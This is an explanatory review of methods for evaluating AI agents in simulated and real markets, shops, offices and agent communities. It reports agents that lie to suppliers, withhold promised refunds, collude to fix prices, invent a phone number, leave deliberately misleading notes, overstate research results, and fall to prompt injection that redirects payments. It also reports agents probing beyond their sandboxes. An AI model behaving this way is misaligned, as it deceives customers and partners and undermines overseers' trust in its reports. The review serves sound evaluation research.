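A market can also do badly because agents buy poorly. Microsoft researchers built *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025) to study markets in which language-model agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or builders, asks them for offers and pays for one. The researchers know what each simulated customer wants and how much the customer values it. They measure consumer welfare as the value of the purchases that meet the customers' needs, minus the prices paid.

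The best models came close to the highest possible welfare, but only when an ideal search showed them the right businesses. Welfare fell as the number of options grew. All the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

Suppose a customer would pay up to 20 for a meal. One restaurant replies first and asks for 16, and another asks for 12 a moment later. An agent that takes the first offer leaves its customer with a gain of 4 instead of 8. If both restaurants have the same costs, allocative efficiency doesn't change, because the first restaurant earns the 4 that the customer loses. In the longer run the damage could be greater, since restaurants would have more reason to invest in speed than in cooking or low prices, but a trial with fixed restaurants cannot measure that effect.

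The researchers also let some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. The methods ranged from false credentials and invented popularity to *prompt injection*, text that tries to override an agent's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of them. Under prompt injection, GPT-4o and some smaller open models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses. If the measure were sellers' revenue, such an attack would look like good salesmanship. Measuring consumer welfare avoids this problem because the researchers fixed the customers' needs before any business tried to persuade the agents.

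These models were from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The measure also leaves out the businesses' profits, and better models won't fix that. The score would go up if customers' agents bargained so well that honest restaurants barely covered their costs.

### A vending machine scored by its bank balance

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on long tasks, scores them on how well they run a business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson give an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices, collect the cash and pay a daily fee of $2. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock. The job resembles the open-ended work of running a small firm, but the agent has a clear task because the designers chose the score in advance.

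Results varied widely between runs of the same model, so the average alone hides failures, as in the coin game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the original study, averaging about $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. A human finished with $844 in a single attempt. In bad runs, models assumed that goods had arrived when they hadn't, forgot orders or went off on strange tangents, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

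Vending-Bench 2, which followed in November 2025, runs for a simulated year and scores agents on their final bank balance. Some suppliers try to overcharge, deliveries can be late and customers may demand refunds. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can compete on price, write to each other and trade, but each is still scored on its own balance.

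In February 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an average of about $8,018, compared with the previous best of $5,478. The post also reports that the model promised a customer a refund for an expired snack and then decided not to pay. To get a better price, it falsely told a supplier that it bought from nobody else. In the Arena, it persuaded its competitors to fix prices with it, and when one asked for help finding suppliers, it recommended expensive ones.

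Each of these actions can raise the score. Withholding a $3.50 refund leaves the balance $3.50 higher, and the benchmark does not record the customer's loss. A cartel can raise the balance of every agent in the Arena, which would appear as improvement in a table of results. Andon Labs found the misconduct by reading what the model had written.

The model's behaviour is hard to judge because its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and there were signs that it knew it was in a simulation. Watching a person who has been told to win a board game at all costs shows little about how they would run a shop. But a company might well give an agent similar instructions, and a high balance alone would not be enough to tell how the agent had followed them. Andon Labs has also let Claude run a real shop with human customers, in Anthropic's Project Vend.

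### What experimenters can and cannot fix in advance

Brewer and Ratan could measure their market's fall from 99% to 7% of its potential only because they knew the potential. Nobody can calculate that figure for a real stock exchange, since traders don't reveal what a share is worth to them. Working out who profits from whom is simpler, but it still requires records that identify both sides of every trade. Scholl and colleagues note that few researchers can obtain such records, though regulators potentially have access to the balance sheets of everyone in a market.

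Even when values are known, evaluators must still choose what to measure. Posada and López-Paredes list several standards economists use to judge an auction, including the sellers' revenue, efficiency, how well it discourages collusion and, in financial markets, how well prices reflect the available information.

Assigned values also remove much of what happens in ordinary commerce. A buyer in a double auction knows from the start that a unit is worth 10 to her, so she never finds out that the product is worse than she thought or that she wanted something else. Sellers cannot invent a product that nobody has assigned a value to. A firm whose main strength is discovering what people want could not show it.

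Even moderate changes in conditions can alter a ranking. In *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, the computer scientist Dave Cliff ran more than 3.4 million simulated trading sessions with several well-known trading programs. The program with the best reputation lost to simpler ones when supply and demand varied over time. Its reputation came from tests with much more stable supply and demand.

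Cliff's programs and the three strategies of Scholl and colleagues stayed the same throughout, whereas real traders keep inventing new strategies. As a next step, Scholl and colleagues suggest letting strategies evolve in an open-ended way, and they leave open whether this would make markets more or less stable.

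## Language-model agents given no task

Andon Labs told its vending-machine agents to maximise a bank balance. Instructions at work are often vaguer. Someone may ask an assistant to look at some proposals, and the assistant has to decide what to do about them. Researchers have begun to study what *language-model agents* do when nobody gives them a goal. These agents are programs in which a large language model chooses actions, uses tools and receives the results.

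Earlier experiments of this kind used nearly empty surroundings. OPEn (2021), by Chuang Gan and colleagues, is a simulated physical world without a task, and Diana Kozachek's *Do what you want* (2026) placed language models in a folder with only a few files. Agents in such places mostly inspect their surroundings repeatedly without starting a project. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), Kozachek and Srivastava point out that an empty folder contains nothing to work on, so they gave agents a workplace instead.

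### Four simulated offices

The workplaces are four public-service offices that divide up a city's participatory budget, plan a hospital's ward cover, assemble a college's course catalogue and monitor a municipality's waterways. Each office is a folder of records, procedures, schedules and notes on the people involved. An agent can list, read and write files, run simple code or declare itself finished. Only the agent changes the folder's contents.

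Each folder also contains *decision levers*, which are matters that need attention, such as an overdue review, a gap in the data or an unfair allocation that shows up only when someone compares two files. The researchers know how each lever should be resolved, so they can check an agent's work against the records.

They used three open prompts:

- "Do what you want."
- "Explore the environment and decide what to do."
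- "You have no assigned task."

A fourth prompt set a task for comparison: "Create a short text file summarizing the files in the directory." Ten models each ran 15 times with every prompt in every office, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

| | Runs that read the domain records | Runs that produced something |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompts | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| Explicit task | 50.0% | 86.0% |

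Agents given no task read a great deal but did little with what they read. Across the whole study, agents spent 27% of their turns re-reading files. When agents were given a task, in half of the runs they never opened the records they were supposed to summarise. That may not always be a fault, since the folder's introductory file might be enough for a short summary.

A further 600 runs used a prompt closer to an ordinary office instruction, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." This hardly changed the results. The nine models also used in the main study mentioned at least one decision lever in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3%.

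### What counts as producing something

A run counts as productive if, in at least one turn, the agent creates something or sets itself a task. This criterion does not separate an empty file from a careful report, or a report with wrong figures from an accurate one. To separate these cases, Kozachek and Srivastava added five outcome classes based on the files that exist when the run ends.

| Outcome | Meaning | Share of runs with open prompts |
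|---|---|---|
| Idle | No file, and the run continued to the turn or time limit | 80.3% |
| Stopped after reading | No file, but the agent read at least five domain files and chose to finish | 2.7% |
| Boilerplate | Only very short or generic files, or files with no specific content | 6.3% |
| Grounded | At least one file with content that the records can confirm, and no errors in it | 9.3% |
| Contradicting | At least one file with a claim that differs from the records | 1.4% |

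The classes change which model looks best. Apertus-8B, a small open model, was the most productive, with 90% of its runs counting as productive, but 52% of its runs ended with nothing except boilerplate. Claude Sonnet 4 was productive in only 32% of runs, yet it left a grounded file in 37%, more than any other model. (The second figure can be higher because each turn gets one main label, so the production rate misses some files.)

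The contradicting class has its own bias, against long reports, because one wrong figure is enough to put a run in it. If each figure has a 2% chance of being wrong, a report with two figures has a 4% chance of containing an error, and a report with 20 figures has a 33% chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 in the 600 extra runs, worked on a decision lever in 87% of its runs, far more than any other model. It was also the only model whose files contradicted the records, which happened in 35% of its runs. An evaluator would need the number of errors per claim to tell whether it was careless or attempted more.

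The idle class probably makes some agents look worse than they are. In 32% of the runs with open prompts, the agent said it needed an instruction but had no way to address anyone. A run that might have ended in a sensible question therefore counts as inaction. How often agents say this also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. In the college office, the small model Qwen2.5-7B said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, in none with one rewording and in all with another, although the three prompts mean the same thing.

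Nine of the ten models came out in 2024 or 2025, and several were small even for that time. Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that stronger models may do much more with an open instruction, though it also ran through different software. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models. The difference between the production rate and the outcome classes doesn't depend on the models' age.

### The same models in an empty sandbox

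Kozachek and Srivastava compared the offices with 1,000 runs of the same ten models in Kozachek's earlier sandbox, counting only the first 50 turns of each run. With open prompts, 16.0% of sandbox runs and 18.7% of office runs were productive, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The correlation between the models' production rankings in the two places was 0.79, so a simple test in an empty folder gives a fair idea of which models will produce most. The amounts still changed a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 11% to 32%, while the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49% to 34%.

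The correlation for reading was only 0.19. The sandbox has just two files beyond the introductory ones, while the offices have nine to eleven, so the sandbox can hardly measure an interest in records. The agent also read something in nearly every office run, which left little variation to rank. The result is a good reason not to infer reading habits from the sandbox, but it isn't strong evidence that those habits change between environments.

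Agents tested their limits less often in the offices. Turns in which they did so, for example by trying to use forbidden code or looking outside their folder, fell from an average of 0.87 per run to 0.34. This fall may apply only to these exact prompts, because when the researchers reworded the prompts in the sandbox, one model's rate dropped from around three turns per run to almost none. An agent that keeps within its limits in a well-stocked office might also behave differently when the folder is empty.

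### Mortal agents that leave notes

An agent in these offices loses nothing by being idle, but in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, it would starve. Twenty agents start on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each has 50 units of energy, loses one at every step, and dies when its energy runs out or at the age of 100 steps. Agents gain energy by walking onto food, which is usually scarce and limited to a few places. They can give energy to neighbours or take it from them, send messages to those nearby, and use energy to produce a child, which inherits the parent's personality settings with small random changes.

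Agents can also write *artifacts*, texts that can remain in the world after their authors die. Other agents can read, edit, carry or destroy them. All the agents use the same language model, which never changes, so a population can accumulate knowledge only through what its members tell each other and what they leave behind.

In the main condition, Core, the prompt tells the agents that they have "no set goal" and suggests exploring, cooperating, fighting or anything else they like. Other conditions change the prompt, the memory, the food or the artifacts. Each condition had five runs of up to 3,000 steps. The table gives averages for six of the eight conditions.

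| Condition | Difference from Core | Steps until the population died out or the run ended | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No Motivation | The prompt gives only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Creative | The prompt encourages agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.6 |
| Long Memory | Agents see their last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Abundance | Long memory and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |
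| Inert | Nobody can read or use an artifact once it exists | 2,251 | 3.3 |

The Creative agents wrote the most, but they neglected food and hardly reproduced, so their populations lasted little longer than one full lifespan. Plentiful food did not help populations survive either. The Abundance and Long Memory conditions differ only in food, and the Abundance populations died out sooner. With five runs per condition and very uneven results, that difference could easily be luck.

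Core does better than No Motivation, Long Memory and Abundance in both columns. But Creative has more artifacts per agent than Core, and Inert, where agents write notes that nobody can read, lasts longer. If an evaluator divides each figure by the highest in its column and takes a weighted average, Core comes first only when survival gets between about 39% and 45% of the weight. Creative comes first when survival gets less than that, and Inert when it gets more, including when the two columns are weighted equally.

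*TerraLingua* prefers Core for its balance and because its agents built on earlier work. The longest chain in which each artifact drew on a previous one averaged 175 artifacts in Core and 51 in Inert, which is a good reason to rank Core above Inert if the aim is a culture that accumulates. But the average was 200 in Long Memory, although its populations died sooner and wrote less. These chain lengths don't clearly support *TerraLingua*'s conclusion that longer memory did not improve cultural development.

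### An AI anthropologist that reads the logs

A single run can produce thousands of artifacts, too many for people to read. *TerraLingua* therefore uses an "AI Anthropologist", a pair of language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) that read the logs after a run.

1. It tags events and behaviour in each agent's log, such as altruism, deception or defending a territory, and then checks the tags against the log.
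2. It does the same for communities, which a separate program identifies from who met, messaged, gave to or stole from whom.
3. It scores the novelty of each artifact from 0 to 5 relative to everything written earlier in the run, and averages five such scores.
4. It works out which earlier artifacts the author drew on.

Reading the logs can reveal what counting actions would miss. One agent left a note warning that there was little food in the south. In its recorded reasoning, the agent stated that it meant the note to mislead others and leave its own path clear. An evaluator who only counted artifacts would have recorded the note as another apparently helpful sign. In another run, some agents posted orders to report to a command hub, and others answered with manifestos for freedom.

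The agents never see the Anthropologist's judgements, so they can't adapt their behaviour to score well. This avoids the problem in *EvoRS*, where scores became less reliable as models learned to raise them, but it doesn't show that the judgements are right. The experimental plan of *TerraLingua* includes a comparison with human assessments, but the main text gives no figure for how well the two agree. Averaging five scores reduces random variation, but not a bias that all five share. *TerraLingua* also measures the complexity of the artifacts without the Anthropologist, using formulas based on properties such as word rarity and how well the text compresses. Artifacts in Core were more complex than those in Inert, which fits the finding about chains of artifacts, but these formulas can't check whether an act was altruistic.

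Human judges might not settle such questions either. Kozachek and Srivastava asked seven specialists to rate runs from the offices. Agreement between two people rating the same run was only 0.36 on how substantial its content was, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Partly for this reason, Kozachek and Srivastava checked files against the records instead of rating the files' quality. *TerraLingua* has no record that could show whether a shared manifesto amounts to an institution.

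### Scoring an agent against its assigned values

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, give an agent values instead of a task, then score how well its behaviour serves them. The agent lives alone in a simulated home. Its character consists of seven weights, adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, for such things as physical security, pleasure, achievement and looking after the home. A language model scores the agent's whole course of behaviour on each value, and the total is

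ΔV = w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂ + … + w₇ΔV₇

where wᵢ is the weight of value i and ΔVᵢ is the gain in it. As with the three agents marked on two tasks, different weights can put a different agent first.

The researchers' own agent, ValuePlanner, averaged 17.1, and four other designs averaged between 7.6 and 11.9. The researchers also had a language model guess the order of each agent's values from its actions alone, then compared the guess with the real order. ValuePlanner scored 0.80 on this comparison, and the others scored between 0.75 and 0.81, so its higher total does not mean that it expressed its values more faithfully. It performed about 16 kinds of action, compared with 7 to 11 for the others, which may have earned it more points on several values at once.

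Some evidence supports the scoring. Thirteen people compared pairs of agents, and their preferences agreed well with the model's scores. In a second study, people who watched ValuePlanner guessed the order of its values better than chance. A version of ValuePlanner that never revised its plan along the way had a slightly higher total score, 18.3, but the difference was well within normal variation. The researchers kept the revisions because they judged the resulting plans more coherent, a benefit they say the total does not fully capture.

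A high total can show that an agent acts in line with the weights it was given, but not that those weights are good. It also can't reveal harm to other people, because nobody else lives in the home. The researchers left out Schwartz's categories of power, tradition and universal care for the same reason. An agent that cares only about achievement could score very well while cheating its suppliers. The weighted sum is also a success function G that somebody chose in advance, by setting weights instead of a task.

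### Fixed worlds and changing ones

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that simulations with fixed tasks and limited change cannot capture real societies, where people keep changing the conditions they then have to adapt to. They want simulations in which agents and environments evolve together, and they welcome unpredictability.

Kozachek and Srivastava criticise fixed environments, but their four offices are also fixed, since no colleague replies and no deadline moves. They chose this deliberately, because when files arrive and colleagues ask questions, it is hard to tell whether the agent set its own direction or merely reacted. In a fixed office, a report the agent writes at turn 30 cannot be a response to something that arrived at turn 29. The disadvantage is that an agent that works well when events prompt it will look idle. The test also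 leaves out new products, rivals and crises, which do most to make success hard to define.

*TerraLingua* is closer to what Chen and colleagues want, but causes are harder to trace in it. A population might die out because of a greedy member, an unlucky pattern of food or a misleading note. Comparing experimental conditions shows the average effect of a change but seldom explains why a particular population died out.

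A compromise would be to script some of the changes. A complaint from a resident could arrive at turn 20 in a randomly chosen half of the runs. Any systematic difference between the two halves would then be an effect of the complaint. This would keep much of the clarity of the fixed office while testing how agents respond to events. However, it could only cover events the experimenter had thought of.

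Neither kind of world determines which outcomes are failures. Kozachek and Srivastava leave that to whoever deploys the agent, and describe how their own university decided. It needed an assistant to advise applicants, and its data-protection requirements narrowed the choice to European models such as Apertus-8B and Mistral-Small-2603. The university counted contradicting files, tests of limits and invalid actions as failures, and boilerplate as a drawback. It chose Mistral, which had almost none of these. Only 3% of Mistral's runs with open prompts were productive, however, compared with 90% for Apertus. An agent that did nothing would have met the university's criteria perfectly. Idleness may be acceptable for an assistant that waits for applicants' questions, but a city that wants an agent to notice an overdue review would have to count it as a failure, and Mistral would then do badly.

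## AI agents in real markets and online communities

The university could check its assistant against a list of failures it had drawn up beforehand. A shop or an online community adds customers, employees and other agents with their own aims, and no list will cover everything they do. One of the best-documented examples is a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

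### Profit and loss in Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs let an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop for about a month in early 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the goods, set the prices and discussed orders with customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

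The shop lost money, most of all when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers. With that discount, an item that cost the shop $2.40 and was priced at $3.00 would sell for $2.25, a loss of 15 cents.

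Claudius's profits don't reflect some of what it did well. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances, though accepting them might have earned it more. Some of its strangest failures also hardly affected the accounts. At the end of March, it invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, and sent alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff when employees told it that it had no body.

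Employees gained from the shop's losses when they bought cubes below cost. Anthropic also benefited, because it wanted to learn how such an agent fails and the month produced many failures. Anthropic still judged Claudius as an employer would, and concluded that it would not hire the agent.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a much healthier business, with few loss-making weeks. Several changes could explain the improvement. Anthropic had switched to newer models, shown Claudius what it had paid for its stock, made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and added a second agent to design merchandise. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most effective changes. This is plausible, but their effect can't be isolated because Anthropic did not run a comparison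 shop with all the other changes and no checks.

Another change was the addition of a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to make Claudius stricter. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Suppose that every item cost $10, and that the shop used to give 100 discounts of $2 and ten full refunds a month, at a total cost of $300. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, the cost would be $340. A manager who tracked only discounts would see an improvement even though the total cost had risen. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual totals, but suggests that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

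The second phase also produced problems that a benchmark designer would be unlikely to think of. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January. Seymour Cash was enthusiastic and drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The agent cancelled the plan after another employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, so it did not affect profits. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

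Claudius's success also depended on who its customers were. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop in their newsroom, the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An evaluator who had seen only the profitable weeks in Anthropic's offices would not have predicted this.

### A shop with a lease and employees

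In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees, and that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent totals $270,000, which the starting budget can't cover. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna's goal was to turn a profit. Luna predicted one within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

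The early results supported the founders. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, an article for retailers, reports total sales of only $2,000. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report, puts the loss at about $13,000 and says Luna calculated that it would need about $500 a day to break even. If that means $500 in sales, the estimate looks too low. Rent is about $250 a day, so if goods cost half their sale price, nothing would be left for wages. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags.

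An early loss is weak evidence against a shop, because most shops pay for fittings and stock before they sell anything. The loss was harder to excuse by September, when a headline from the local news site SFGATE, relayed by Slashdot, said that Andon Market had no customers and was losing money fast. But nobody had given a human manager the same budget on the same street, so it is hard to know how much of the loss to blame on Luna.

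The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, told Observer that they cared more about learning what an agent can and cannot handle than about retail profits. Backlund thinks Luna can buy, price and hire, but may lack the strategic ability to turn these tasks into a profitable business. This would be difficult to observe by testing each task separately.

Luna's employees have their own reasons to care how it behaves. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot its own policy and had to be reminded of it before dismissing someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. An owner might approve of the dismissal, but an employee might object to a manager who forgets the rules and then enforces them. bzh.life reports that Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. Andon Labs is the legal employer, and its human staff arrange pay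 when Luna cancels a shift. This protects the employees, but Luna's mistakes then take up staff time that the shop's accounts may not include.

Anthropic also had agents trade with each other on behalf of people in *Project Deal*. One Claude agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, explaining that its human had allowed it to buy one thing under $5 as a gift to itself. Unlike the buyers in the market experiments, this agent had no assigned value for the good, and it is unclear what ping-pong balls could be worth to it, so there is no way to calculate the gain from this sale.

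### Skill and luck in Alpha Arena

Trading accounts are easier to score than shops because there is little room to dispute how much money they hold. In October 2025, the company Nof1 started Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade with real money. In the first season, six models each received $10,000 and the same instructions and market data, and traded cryptocurrency futures for 17 days. They could trade with borrowed money, which increases both gains and losses. Nof1's results, rounded, were as follows.

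| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

In Nof1's next season, called 1.5, eight models traded US stocks for about two weeks under four sets of rules. An experimental version of Grok 4.20 won with an average return of about 12%, so Qwen did not repeat its earlier success.

These differences look enormous, but the contests were much too short to show which model trades best. Scholl and colleagues' rule for comparing Sharpe ratios also works for a single strategy. The *t-statistic* is the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds what luck alone would give on average, and researchers often require a value of at least 2. For a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of S that trades for T years, its expected value is

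t ≈ S√T

A strategy that matches the share index's Sharpe ratio of 0.5 therefore needs 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Seventeen days is about 0.047 years, which gives an expected t-statistic of only 0.11. A trader with this much skill has about a 54% chance of making a profit in 17 days, compared with 50% for one with no skill. To reach a t-statistic of 2 in that time, a model would need a Sharpe ratio of more than 9, which would be extraordinary for any investor.

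Picking the winner afterwards makes luck even harder to rule out, because somebody has to come first. The six returns in the first season average −28%, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points, so Qwen finished roughly 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If six equally skilled traders had normally distributed results, the best would typically finish about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. Qwen's result is therefore close to what we would expect from luck alone. This doesn't prove that the models were equally good, and the average loss may well reflect bad trading. But the models traded the same few currencies, so one unlucky price movement could have hurt several of them at once.

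Running many copies of each model would show how much its decisions vary, but all the copies would trade in the same 17 days. If Qwen's trading style happened to suit those days, most of its copies would do well, and the evaluator would still know little about how it would perform the following year.

### Counting activity in AI Village and Moltbook

AI Digest has run AI Village since April 2025. In it, several agents have their own computers and share a group chat. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, list some of the goals AI Digest has given the agents, such as raising money for charity, organising events and finding subscribers for a newsletter. They put the cost at about $50,000 a year and report that the agents often invented facts and got stuck in unproductive loops, although models from late 2025 were noticeably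 better.

Results for such goals can be counted. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in their first project, and 23 people came to an event they organised in a San Francisco park. But in the early months, visitors to the website could give the agents advice in their chat. Some donors and guests were presumably curious about the experiment, and might not have responded to the same appeal from an unknown person. The totals therefore reflect the project's publicity as well as the agents' ability. Counting activity can also give agents credit for causing a nuisance, as when they tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

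Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is much larger. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts its membership at over two million. Membership is a poor guide to the number of independent participants, however. In February, the security company Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents then registered belonged to about 17,000 people, or some 88 agents per owner. People could also post directly while posing as agents.

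*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to estimate human involvement. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person has stepped in. The study could not trace any of the platform's most famous episodes, such as the founding of a religion, to a clearly autonomous account. But this indirect method would miss a person who told an agent to found a religion and then let it post on schedule.

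### Probing a community with planted questions

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether Moltbook as a group could achieve more than its best members could alone. Watching ordinary conversations would not have settled this, because there are no right answers to compare them with. They therefore introduced *probing agents*, accounts that looked like ordinary members but posted problems with known answers. After posting, these agents did not steer the discussion. There were three kinds of problem:

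1. *Joint reasoning* used 2,158 very difficult questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam.
2. *Information synthesis* used 103 simple arithmetic problems, with the necessary facts spread over comments from several probing agents.
3. *Basic interaction* used 50 counting games, in which a member only had to read the last number and post the next one.

Members left no comments on 98.4% of the difficult questions posted, 90% of the arithmetic problems and 70% of the counting games. The comments included a correct answer to 0.19% of the difficult questions, whereas on their own GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

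This comparison mostly measures participation. Only 35 questions received comments, so Moltbook would have scored 1.6% even if every comment had been correct. On those 35 questions, members found four correct answers, GPT-5.2 found five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found seven. These differences are too small to show that the group reasons worse than the models. On the arithmetic problems, 11 of 12 attempts were correct, which suggests that members can combine information when they try.

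The discussions did little to help others either. Li and colleagues removed comments that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models. Three then answered more of the 35 questions correctly, one answered the same number and five answered fewer. Another analysis found that over three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. Discussions elsewhere on Moltbook, away from the planted questions, were also shallow and rarely went beyond a single round of replies.

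These results are good evidence that a large number of agents does not automatically become a problem-solving group. They are weaker evidence that Moltbook is failing as a community. Its members had not agreed to answer exam questions. A human forum might also ignore a stranger who posted one, but Li and colleagues did not test this. The probing agents gave the community a task for the test, and a club that exists for gossip could fail that test and still satisfy its members.

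Evaluators can also overlook a group that does work together. If supposedly isolated agents find a way to exchange messages, scoring each agent alone will not show what the group is doing.

### Open-world evaluation and its first case

Kapoor and colleagues use the term *open-world evaluation* for trials such as Project Vend and AI Village. These usually involve one or a few tasks that would each take a person days or weeks, in a setting with real users or services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators read the logs closely instead of relying on an average score. None of these features is essential, and some of the trials Kapoor and colleagues include took place in closed environments.

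The term "open-world evaluation" can be misleading here, because such an evaluation usually does set a task. In the first one that Kapoor and colleagues ran themselves, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw had to build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. The team first did two practice runs that stopped before submission, then gave the agent its own computer and accounts, recorded everything it did and checked its progress daily.

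The agent spent about 45 minutes making a breathing-exercise app, writing a privacy policy and filling in Apple's forms. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had forgotten where to find its login details. The trial cost about $1,000. Making and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

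The agent met the main criterion, which was to publish the app. However, the logs show that it made up a telephone number for Apple's form. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. The agent did find a cheaper way to check for replies without anyone suggesting it, which cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that it was being tested and that they would count avoidable requests for help. They acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to make up the number instead of asking. They defend telling it about the test by arguing that an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. This argument is reasonable for ability, but it doesn't apply to honesty, since an agent may behave more honestly when it knows that someone is watching.

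Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge three limits of their method. Other researchers can hardly repeat a trial exactly, because websites change and later agents may find accounts of earlier trials online. The logs can be so long that reviewers miss important events, which is also a risk for the AI Anthropologist in *TerraLingua*. Researchers also cannot rank agents from a few trials. Two agents that each succeed in half of their attempts are equally good, but if each gets one attempt, there is a 50% chance that only one succeeds.

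They recommend six practices for anyone who runs and reports such a trial:

1. State which ability the trial measures and what a success would show.
2. Record when, why and how people helped.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent while it works, perhaps with a second agent that reports anything unusual.
5. Do practice runs to find faults in the setup.
6. Report the cost.

The second rule would help readers of the AI Village results judge how much the visitors contributed. The third lets outsiders check a conclusion even if they can't repeat the trial. None of the rules would show why Claudius's profits improved. To find that out, Anthropic would have needed to change one thing at a time or run several comparable shops.

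### Research scored from its records

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, try to make reading logs more systematic. They study agents that do research, such as designing a chip or finding a faster way to train a model. Their method assesses whether the agent handled evidence well during the work and ignores the final result. A language model picks out the claims the agent wrote down and the experiments it ran, and a program checks that every quotation appears in the record. The method then links each claim to the experiments that tested it. Only the result of an action can support or refute a claim, so an agent earns no credit for writing that it expects or has proved something.

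Most of the scores are the share of opportunities that the agent took:

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered

For example, one agent launched 62 experiments. In 30 of them, it read the result, reached a conclusion and did not later withdraw it, so it scored 30/62, or 0.48, on that measure. Shi and colleagues give separate scores for evidence, experiments, the revision of refuted ideas, and the avoidance of cheating. They do not combine the four scores, so they do not have to choose the relative weights of qualities such as careful experiments and honesty. Within each score, they weight the measures equally.

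They applied the method to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. For two of the three benchmarks, they could also compare the agents' conclusions with the logged results. The table shows how often an experiment really beat the best earlier result in the same run.

| The agent's conclusion | Training-speed contest | Chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% |

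Most of the claimed improvements were therefore not real by this standard. In the training-speed contest, experiments that the agents called improvements were still much more likely than others to be real improvements. In chip design, they were no more likely to be real improvements than experiments the agent had not commented on. The standard is fairly strict, since it would count an agent as wrong for correctly noting an improvement on its previous attempt if an earlier attempt had done even better.

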